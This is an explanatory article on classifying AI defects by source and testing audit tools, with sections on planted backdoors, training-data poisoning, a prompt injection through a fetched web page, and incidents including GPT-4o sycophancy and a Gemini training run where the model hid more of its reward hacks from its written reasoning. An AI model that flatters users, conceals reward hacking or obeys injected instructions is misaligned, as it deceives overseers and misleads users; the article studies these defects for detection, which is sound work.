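# Sorting AI defects by where they enter: training data, weights and deployment inputs

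## Three places where a defect can enter an AI system

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the function gives acceptable answers on a collection of examples. This makes faults harder to find than in ordinary software, where an engineer can read the code and look for the wrong line. A network may have billions of weights, and a weight seldom means anything on its own.

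A *defect* is a fault in an AI system's data, weights or inputs that makes the system behave wrongly or learn something that will make it do so. An *audit tool* is any method for finding out whether a model has a defect, and which one. Researchers have produced many such tools, and it is often unclear which ones work. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) proposed sorting defects by where they enter the system and testing tools on each kind separately. Their scheme is based on two short formulas.

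### Training and use

Take a program that sorts photographs into birds and dogs. Its developers begin with a set of images, X_train, and a correct answer, or label, for each image, Y_train. The network is a function f, and the Greek letter θ stands for all its weights together. A loss function L measures how far the network's answers lie from the labels. Training is a search for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

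θ = argmin L(X_train, Y_train; θ)

("Argmin" is shorthand for "the value of θ at which the loss is smallest".) Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the loss as an average over n examples, (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ), where z_i is one image together with its label. Every example therefore has some pull on the final weights. Once training ends, the developers leave θ alone and run the network on new images:

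y_test = f_θ(x_test)

The two lines describe standard supervised learning, and Adebayo and colleagues limit their scheme to that setting. A defect can be in the training examples, the weights or the new input.

| Source | Example | Where the fault sits |
|---|---|---|
| Data defect | Birds always on blue sky | argmin L(**X_spurious**, Y_train; θ) |
| Data defect | Wrong labels | argmin L(X_train, **Y_wrong**; θ) |
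| Weight defect | Weights accidentally reset | f with **θ_init** in place of θ |
| Weight defect | A layer accidentally frozen in training | argmin over **only part of θ** |
| Input defect | Domain shift | f_θ(**x_shifted**) |
| Input defect | Pre-processing mismatch | f_θ(**x_misprocessed**) |

### Data, weights and inputs

A *data defect* is a fault in the training examples or their labels. Adebayo and colleagues' usual example is a collection in which every bird appears against a blue sky. The labels are all correct, but blue sky predicts the label "bird" as well as a beak does, so the network can learn to associate sky with birds. This error is called a spurious correlation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives the example of cows that always stand on grass. Such a fault can stay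 hidden as long as birds keep appearing against sky, including in a test set that the developers took from the same collection. The 2020 definition therefore covers associations that will cause errors as well as the errors themselves.

Wrong labels are a more mundane defect. They commonly arise when developers scrape data from the web and have non-experts annotate it with no budget for quality control, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). Language models can also have defects that come from training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the company's researchers eventually found training data that caused this.

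A *weight defect* is a fault that gets into the parameters by some route other than training on faulty data. For example, a bug in the surrounding code might re-initialise the weights, replacing the trained values with random starting values, shortly before the model is used. The training examples and the new image are fine, but θ is wrong. A frozen layer is a less obvious case. A network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each with its own weights, and a mistake in the training code can hold one layer fixed while the rest learn. This fault occurs during training, so it belongs to the first formula, but it still counts as a weight defect because the examples are sound and the error is in how the procedure set θ.

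An *input defect* is a mismatch between what the model receives in use and what its developers trained it for. Under domain shift, the inputs come from a different population. For example, a classifier of ten dog breeds may receive an eleventh breed and must still pick one of the ten. In a pre-processing mismatch, the deployed program prepares inputs differently from how the developers prepared them in training. The developers may have rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, while the deployed program passes on raw values from 0 to 255. In both cases the picture itself may be fine, and another model might handle it well.

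"Source" in this scheme means the point where a defect enters the system. Koh and Liang observe that weights derive from the training data, so a data defect also leaves traces in the weights, and a tool that reads only the weights may detect it. Some defects cannot be sorted this way at all, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the 2020 paper, called the categorisation "neither sound nor complete".

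Adebayo and colleagues speak of data, model and test-time *contamination*, but "data contamination" now usually refers to test questions that have leaked into a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability. A leaked question damages the measurement, even though it may be a flawless training example. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) uses "dev/test contamination" in a related sense, for developing a tool on the same exercise that later scores it. The terms data defect, weight defect and input defect avoid this confusion.

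### From sanity checks to a question about tools

The scheme grew out of a narrower worry about saliency maps. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image, in which the bright pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered most to the network's answer. People tended to judge these maps by eye, so a method seemed to work if, for example, it highlighted the bird in a photo of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, an image-processing routine that traces outlines without using a network, can highlight the bird too, so a convincing map may contain no information about the model.

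They proposed two tests. In the first, the tester draws the map for a trained network, replaces the trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. In the second, the tester shuffles the labels of the training set, trains another network on the shuffled version and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on whatever the tester scrambled. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same explanation as one trained on the real diagnoses, that explanation has nothing to do with the relation between scan and diagnosis.

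Tests of this sort can rule out an explanation method, but passing them is only weak evidence that the method is useful, because a method that reacts when a whole network is randomised might still miss a small, realistic fault. The 2020 paper uses more realistic versions of both manipulations, replacing random weights with an accidental reset and shuffled labels with a training set in which some labels are wrong. It also adds spurious backgrounds and input-side faults. Instead of grading methods as pass or fail, it examines "which explanation methods are effective for which classes of model bugs".

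A method that works for one kind of defect may not work for another. Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a method should work equally well for mislabelled examples and spurious correlations, and whether one that is sensitive to the weights should also detect domain shift. There is no obvious reason to expect either. Even if a tool's success varies between defects, their source may not be the reason. If its results differ as much between two data defects as between a data defect and a weight defect, sorting by source will not tell a tester much.

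### Why testers plant defects

To score an audit tool, a tester has to know what defect, if any, the model has, and this is rarely possible with a model taken from the real world. If the tool reports nothing, the model may be sound, or the tool may be unable to detect its defect. If a heat map highlights a patch of sky, the highlight may reflect the defect or just noise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) acknowledges that in general nobody knows what the "correct" map looks like.

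To know what a tool should find, testers usually add a *planted defect*, one they put in on purpose. If they paste every bird onto a sky background, they know that a good tool should point to the background. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, apply the same reasoning to *backdoors*, also called trojans, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They trained an image classifier to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. A tool succeeds if it helps a person discover the fork. Language model researchers call a model with a deliberate, known fault a *model organism*, a term from biology.

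Planting defects also lets testers count both missed defects and false alarms. The *catch rate* is the share of defective models that a tool identifies, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. Testers need both rates because a tool that flags every model has a perfect catch rate but can't distinguish defective models from sound ones.

The drawback is that implanted defects may not resemble real ones, since someone had to think of them first. Casper and colleagues say that rediscovering implanted trojans is not a sufficient measure of a tool's value, and Anthropic cautions that implanted behaviours may be unrepresentative of those in real models.

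### Families of audit tool

Testing tools differ in the access they require. *Black-box* tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* tools also read or change its internals. Some tools also need the training data, which is often a problem. Reese and colleagues note that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the original data.

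*Feature attribution* methods, which include saliency maps, score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel changes slightly. For a toy model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different explanation. Other methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, fit a simple approximation of the model near the input. Still others, such as guided back-propagation, modify the rules for passing relevance backwards through the network.

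*Training-point ranking* goes from a prediction back to the examples most responsible for it. The underlying question is what the model would have done without a given example. An exact answer requires one retraining per example, which is infeasible for large language models, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out. Koh and Liang therefore adapted an estimate from statistics, the influence function. Deleting example z changes the loss on a test case z_test by roughly

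(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. A training example strongly influences a prediction when the two gradients are closely related and the resulting change in the weights barely raises the loss on the other examples. The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss with well-behaved curvature. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, so the ranking is approximate and testers have to check how accurate it is.

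Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies for detecting backdoors. *Trigger inversion* starts from a suspected misbehaviour and searches for an input pattern that would cause it, which takes a lot of computing. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is quick because it doesn't run the model on any input, and it benefits from having a set of reference models for comparison.

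*Activation readers* work on activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output. Two established methods are sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that a person can interpret, and the logit lens, which decodes activations from partway through a model as if they were its final output. Newer readers produce plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. If a model has been trained to hint at the word "tree" without ever using it, a tester can give the activation reader that model's activations and ask for the word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have one model describe an activation in words and another rebuild the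 activation from that description alone. The more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, the better the description is judged to be.

An *investigator agent* is a language model that audits another model by itself, using whatever tools the tester provides. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a chat interface and varied the additional tool, measuring each tool's worth by the agent's success with it. One practical advantage of agents is that a tester can start any number of them from the same initial state, whereas a human auditor, as Anthropic notes, cannot attempt an exercise afresh after learning the answer.

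### Two measures of likeness

Many tests of feature attribution come down to comparing two heat maps, and Adebayo and colleagues use two numbers for this.

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) measures how alike two images look. It compares their brightness, contrast and pattern one small window at a time, then averages the results into a score, which is 1 for identical images.

*Rank correlation*, in the version due to Spearman, ignores appearance and compares orderings. The tester ranks all pixels from most to least important in each map and calculates

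ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of pixel i (the formula holds when there are no ties). Take four pixels that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one map and 2, 1, 4, 3 in the other. Each rank differs by one, the squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. It also matters whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores. Without them, a pixel that counted strongly against the answer ranks as high as one that counted strongly for it.

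In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 photographs against random noise to see what unrelated maps would score. On average, both SSIM and rank correlation were within a thousandth of zero. But two heat maps of the same photograph will often share its outlines whatever the state of the network, so an SSIM well above zero is weak evidence that two models work alike. The measures can also disagree. If two maps are nearly blank except for a smudge in the same corner, they look much the same, but the order of the thousands of nearly blank pixels may be arbitrary, which lowers the rank correlation.

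A high similarity score is good when a tester compares a heat map with a mask of the planted sky background, because it means that the tool has highlighted the defect. But when the tester compares heat maps from a sound model and a defective one, a high score is bad, because it means that the tool's output barely reflects the difference between the models.

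## Deciding where a defect came from

Adebayo and colleagues planted every defect they studied, so they knew where each one came from. Developers who find a wrong answer in a working product don't know its source. The 2020 paper has no procedure for tracing it, but its two formulas suggest one. Developers can swap one part of the system for a version they know to be sound, leave the rest alone, and see whether the failure goes away.

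### Three substitutions

The easiest part to substitute is the input. Developers run the same model on inputs that resemble its training examples. If the failure disappears, it depends on something about the deployment inputs.

To test the weights, developers replace the deployed copy with a trusted one, such as a backup from the end of training, and run the failing input again. This detects only damage that occurred after the backup. If a bug froze one layer during training, the backup has the same fault, and the developers have to fix the training code and retrain on the same examples.

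To test whether the data caused the failure, the developers correct the training examples, train a new network from random starting weights and give it the failing input. Retraining also replaces the weights, so it would fix a failure caused by accidentally resetting them too. The developers therefore need a control, a second network trained with the same code on the original examples. If the control fails but the network trained on corrected data does not, the data are responsible.

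Lawyers use similar reasoning when they ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This reasoning works well when there is a single cause.

### A classifier that relies on background

For their spurious-correlation test, Adebayo and colleagues pasted all the birds onto skies and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. When they showed the trained network skies and bamboo forests without animals, it gave the label that went with the background 97 percent of the time, so it had clearly learned the association.

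Suppose this network now receives a photograph of a dog against the sky and answers "bird". If the developers try a dog in front of bamboo instead, the network answers correctly. If they restore the backup, it still labels the dog against the sky a "bird", because the weights haven't changed since training. If they retrain with both animals on mixed backgrounds, the background no longer predicts the label, so the new network should also answer "dog" for the original photograph.

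The table sets this result beside what one would expect from three simpler defects.

| Defect | Familiar inputs | Backup of the weights | Retraining on corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Failure stays | Failure stays | Failure goes |
| Weights reset after training | Failure stays | Failure goes | Failure goes |
| Pixel values on the wrong scale | Failure goes | Failure stays | Failure stays |
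| Birds always on sky | Failure goes | Failure stays | Failure goes |

Each row is different, so the procedure distinguishes these four defects. Adebayo and colleagues class the sky problem as a data defect, but the experiment shows only that the failure needs both a one-sided training set and an input that departs from it. Attributing the failure to the data also requires assuming that a program for sorting animals should cope with a dog against the sky, and that its training set should have prepared it for one.

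The same question arises with domain shift. In the dog-breed example, a classifier of ten breeds receives an eleventh. Its developers could also fix that failure by adding the eleventh breed to the training set and retraining, and the results would then match the bottom row of the table. The two cases differ in what the developers intended, because they meant to cover dogs against the sky but not the eleventh breed. If they had sold the product as a classifier of all breeds, the missing one would be a gap in the data. Anyone who uses these substitutions should therefore write down the intended range of inputs beforehand. Otherwise they can extend "corrected data" to include whatever input has just failed, which would make nearly every input defect a data defect.

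### Defects with more than one cause

Adebayo and colleagues concede that their scheme "might not neatly capture bugs that result from a combination of factors". Such combinations are common. When a failure needs two causes at once, removing either one fixes it, so both appear responsible. But if two faults would each produce the failure alone, removing only one changes nothing. For example, if a program has reset its weights and also passes on pixels at the wrong scale, neither restoring the backup nor correcting the scale will help on its own. Developers who try one substitution at a time would wrongly rule out both faults.

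A backdoor needs both a cause, in training or later tampering, and a trigger during use. If an attacker planted it through poisoned training examples, it behaves like the sky problem. The failure disappears when the trigger is absent, survives a restored backup, and disappears after retraining on clean data. The substitutions therefore can't distinguish sabotage from an accident. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts a model picks up from ordinary data, and warn that an attacker could exploit them just like planted ones.

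A backdoor learned from poisoned training examples can produce the same behavior as one an attacker later added by editing the weights, because data defects also end up in the weights. Restoring a backup from the end of training can show which happened, since the backup will contain the backdoor only if the model learned it from the examples.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors in image models and sorts them by "injection stage": poisoned datasets, modified parameters, and manipulation of inputs in use. These stages closely match the three sources of the 2020 scheme. But the survey treats injection stage as one of several independent dimensions, and it allows a single attack to appear under more than one heading. Some attacks, such as AdvTrojan, which the survey describes, belong under more than one because they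 combine methods. AdvTrojan works only when a poisoned model receives an input to which the attacker has added a calculated disturbance.

Another attack in the survey involves all three sources. The attacker trains a model that looks harmless but gains a backdoor when a single bit is flipped in the memory of the machine running it. A trigger in the input then activates the backdoor. Reloading the model file would undo the flipped bit and stop the failure. The developers might reasonably conclude that they had a hardware fault and keep using the model, even though flipping that bit again would restore the backdoor.

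Where a defect entered can also depend on whose system is under investigation. Many companies download a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns images into useful features, and train a small classifier of their own on top. Abbasi and colleagues report that a backdoor in the encoder can carry over to the classifiers built on it. Such a company can check all its own examples and retrain on them without removing the fault, because each new classifier uses the same encoder. The fault entered the company's system through the encoder's weights, although it may have entered the encoder itself through the data its builder used.

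### Underspecification and misplaced goals

All of this assumes that repeating a training run produces much the same model. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that it may not. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs with the same code, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs with corruptions such as pixelation.

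The paper's term for this is *underspecification*. Many different solutions look equally good on the training set and the usual test, and training arrives at one of them by chance. Suppose a developer has a copy that does badly on pixelated images and replaces its weights with those of a sibling that does well. The failure goes away, so the weights seem to be the source of the defect, even though nobody damaged them and the training code worked correctly.

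Chance can also make innocent data look guilty. Say that 60 percent of training runs produce the failure whether or not anyone corrects the data. A developer who trains one network on the original examples and one on the corrected examples will see the original fail and the corrected version succeed with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. About one time in four, then, a single comparison would blame the data wrongly. The remedy is to train several networks on each version and compare how often they fail:

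effect of the data = (share of failures with original data) − (share of failures with corrected data)

Even with a reliable estimate, it is unclear how to classify an underspecified model. The training set has too few examples of the right kind to rule out the bad solutions, though none of its examples is wrong. One can call this a data defect if the deployed model was meant to handle pixelated images, but in a weaker sense than a wrong label is.

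A related problem affects *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end, still dodging the obstacles. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

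The coin example resembles the blue sky example. Putting the coin back at the end of the level hides the failure, and varying its position during training makes the failure much rarer. The reward was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. A developer who saw only the agent's behaviour might suspect the reward, but retraining the agent with the same correct reward and the coin always in the same place could easily produce the same failure.

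### Entrances outside the three classes

Sometimes the reward is at fault, and the 2020 scheme has no obvious class for that. Its training formula includes a loss function, L, along with data and weights, but none of the three classes covers an error in L.

Reese and colleagues show how much damage a changed reward can do. They trained agents to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. An agent that reached the goal at step t, out of a maximum of T, earned 1 − 0.9 t/T, so arriving halfway through the allotted time earned 0.55. In one version, they altered the reward so that once an agent had seen five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it earned its reward by stepping into one of them. The agent's observations contained nothing foreign, because the lava was placed at random and the cross could also appear in an unaltered game.

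The report concludes that altering the reward alone is often enough to plant a backdoor in such an agent, though in this experiment the team also put the cross in some layouts so that training would take a reasonable time. The example is hard to sort by source. The agent generates its own examples as it plays, and the reward rule scores them as they arrive, so there is no fixed collection to clean. A bad reward could still arguably be filed under wrong labels, since rewards can be seen as the labels of reinforcement learning. The relevant substitution is to correct the rule and train again.

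A defect can also enter through the network's design, or architecture. Someone can build a hidden behaviour into the structure of the function f, so that it doesn't depend on particular values of θ. Reese and colleagues left such backdoors out of their programme because a buyer can find them fairly easily by comparing the network's definition with the published design. The 2020 paper is inconsistent about whether to include architecture, since its introduction lists "model specification" among the things that can be defective, but its later definition of model contamination mentions only parameters.

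A language model's input can also include the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and retrieved text, such as web pages that a program fetches and adds to the user's question. A fault in either need not be a mismatch with training. If a fetched page contains an instruction to recommend a certain product, and the model obeys, the text may look much like the instructions in its training data, but the model should not have followed an instruction from that page. Developers can test whether the added text caused the defect by deleting that text and asking the question again.

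Finally, a defect can come from the serving code, the software that runs the model for its users. The formula f_θ(x) doesn't account for errors in carrying out the calculation. A program has to split the calculation among many chips, translate it into their instructions and choose words from the resulting probabilities. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the answer even when the data, weights and input are sound. Engineers can check for such a mistake by running the same weights and input on a different implementation.

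### How developers traced real failures

InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults of this last kind at Anthropic in August and September 2025. A routing error sent requests to servers configured for requests of a different length. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models. The third fault was in the compiler, which translates the model's code for those chips. This fault interfered with the step that picks the most probable next words, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

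Users' complaints revealed the problem. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the postmortem quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by September 12, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

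A symptom alone is a poor guide to where a defect came from. One example of the corrupted output in the postmortem was Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages had a very similar symptom, but its fault came from training data.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later incident in which the tracing is easier to follow. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the API, through which other companies' software uses the models directly, was unaffected. This check was in effect a substitution. The models worked normally without the product around them, so the fault was probably in the product.

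It had three faults. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, and the model lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer.

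Engineers found the effect of that line by ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both models they tested. The session bug took over a week to identify. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce.

Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, and together they looked like one general decline. A developer who checked only whether the complaints stopped after a repair might have wrongly ruled out each change in turn, because the others could keep the complaints going. When there are several faults at once, the developer has to measure how much of the failure each substitution removes.

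In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. This defect came from training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

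Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring. OpenAI then changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

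Neither remedy showed where the defect came from. The new prompt suppressed a behaviour that came from training, so a repair can work in a part of the system where nothing was wrong. Restoring the old weights undid the whole update, including the changes involving memory, fresher data and the new reward signal. Each had seemed beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. Testing that properly would require training a model for every combination, or eight models for three changes. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account describes no such experiment.

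Google made a more direct comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut that doesn't do the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over its course, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

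Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google found the fault because it measured the solutions separately. To trace the cause, the company looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the shortcuts more common, since that might have happened during training anyway.

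## Planting defects in training data

A tester who plants a defect in the training data knows where it came from, but still has to check that the model learned it. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues set out how to do this for text classifiers in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021). They call a planted shortcut a *decoy* and describe it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of examples that contain the decoy. Productivity is the share of those examples that carry the decoy's most common label, so a productivity of 1 means that every example with the decoy has the same label.

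In one case, Idahl and colleagues deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. To check that a model had adopted this decoy, they tested it on a set that still included such reviews. Its accuracy on reviews containing "movie" was 47.5 percent, no better than guessing, although the decoy covered less than 3.3 percent of the examples. Every review left after the deletion was a normal sentence. They prefer this to an earlier decoy that inserted the word "text" or "video" at a random place in each review, because anyone who read a few of those sentences would notice the fault without an audit tool.

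### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

The background decoy that Adebayo and colleagues planted in 2020 is much stronger, because the background matched the label in every training image. The network clearly learned to use the background, since it scored 97 percent on empty backgrounds.

The researchers then made heat maps for 190 images with 15 feature attribution methods and used SSIM to compare the maps with two masks, pictures of what a correct map should look like. The strict mask is bright over the whole background and dark over the animal. To make the relaxed mask, they weighted the strict mask by the map of the same background without an animal. If a map of an empty bamboo forest highlights only a few stems, those stems are bright in the relaxed mask and the rest are dim.

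All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed mask. On the strict mask, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad Squared scored 0.063 and VarGrad 0.075. Both had done very well on the relaxed mask, where VarGrad scored highest.

The likely reason is that both methods involve squaring. SmoothGrad adds random noise to 50 copies of an image and averages their gradients. SmoothGrad Squared squares that average, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Squaring exaggerates the differences between pixels, so scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1, 0.25 and 0.01, and most of the map goes nearly dark. This makes the map a poor match for the strict mask, in which the whole background is bright. But a network may need only a few stems to recognise bamboo, and a map that highlights just those stems could be faithful.

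The relaxed mask avoids this problem but is partly circular, since it compares a method's output with more output of the same kind. A method that merely traces outlines would trace the same bamboo stems with or without a dog in front of them, and would lose points only where the dog stands. Guided back-propagation, which responds little to changes in a network's upper layers, still scored 0.82. The comparison also used only the defective network, so we don't know how a sound network's maps would have scored on the same pictures. The scores are good evidence that the maps emphasised the background, but weaker evidence that the defect caused this.

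### Flipped labels

For their second data defect, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training images, about 860 of 8,600. The network trained on these labels had an accuracy of 88 percent on test images, compared with 94 percent for the normal network. For each mislabelled image they examined, they compared a map from this network with one from a network trained on the image with its correct label. The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods.

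Shared outlines may account for some of this similarity, but a heat map would probably miss a wrong label anyway, because the method computes the map from the image and the network without using the label in the training file. The label can affect the map only through the weights, which thousands of other examples also shaped.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "bird". If the network classifies it as a dog despite the label, the map highlights the dog. If the network memorised the label and classifies it as a bird, the map may well still highlight the dog, because that is the part of the photograph the network recognises. The map doesn't reveal the wrong label in either case, and a person could find it more easily by comparing the label with the picture. The network's accuracy on the training set was about 93 percent, but a network that classified every image correctly would have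 matched only 90 percent of the labels, so this one probably memorised some of the wrong labels. In the 2020 user study, people rejected this model mainly because of its predictions.

The same 15 methods detected the blue sky but largely missed the wrong labels, although both defects come from the training data. This seems to be because the sky occupies a region of the image that a heat map can highlight, while a wrong label does not.

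### Ranking the training examples

Training-point ranking is better suited to label errors because it scores the training examples themselves, including their labels. To derive their influence function, Koh and Liang give an example z a small extra weight ε in the training loss:

θ_ε = argmin [(1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)]

At the minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. If ε is small, the weights move only a short distance, Δ, and the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The new minimum therefore satisfies

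HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, or Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, because each example starts with a weight of 1/n. Multiplying the resulting change in the model's weights by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the influence formula, (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

To look for wrong labels, Koh and Liang put the training example in the place of the test case. The result, called *self-influence*, estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if it had never trained on it. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, their formula reduces to

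(1/n) (1 − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The last part is large when the example is unusual. Suppose the model is 90 percent sure that an email is spam. If the recorded label is "spam", then (1 − p)² is 0.01. If someone has flipped the label, it is 0.81, so the self-influence is 81 times as high.

Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 training emails after flipping 10 percent of the labels at random. They simulated an inspector who checks emails and corrects any wrong label. The inspector found the flipped labels sooner by checking emails in order of self-influence than by checking them at random or starting with the highest training loss. The result held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

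They also planted a subtler defect in the training data of a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data contained 24 young children, of whom 3 had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The reason was hard to see from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers ranked the roughly 20,000 training patients by their influence on one of these errors, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

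Both models were simple enough to satisfy the formula's assumptions, but the formula can also work well for neural networks. In a small image network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of removing training examples. They had to add a constant to the curvature to make the calculation work.

Adebayo and colleagues also briefly tried influence functions on their two data defects. For images with a planted background, 91 percent of the 86 most influential training images were also "spurious". They give no base rate, and if half of the training set had the same background, a random choice would score 50 percent. For wrong labels, in a trial with 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set. Finding one particular image by checking in random order would take about half the set on average.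 Both results are promising, but the researchers say the methods need much more testing.

### When the auditor does not know what to look for

In these experiments the testers knew which defect they had planted, so they could choose images that exposed it. An auditor usually doesn't know the defect and can't do this. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on some of the images.

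The researchers planted three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal appeared with only one class. To check whether a model had learned a signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that moved to the planted class. They called this share the *spurious score*. They classed a model as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and signal.

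They then made several comparisons between heat maps:

- A spurious model's map of an image with the signal, against a mask of the signal. A high SSIM means that the method can confirm a known defect.
- A spurious model's map of an ordinary image, against a normal model's map of the same image. A high SSIM means that an auditor who has only ordinary images will see nothing odd.
- A normal model's map of an image with the signal, against the mask or the spurious model's map. A high SSIM means that the method is prone to false alarms.

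The table gives the similarity to the mask for four attribution methods. Higher is better for spurious models and worse for normal ones.

| Signal and task | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hand X-rays | Spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
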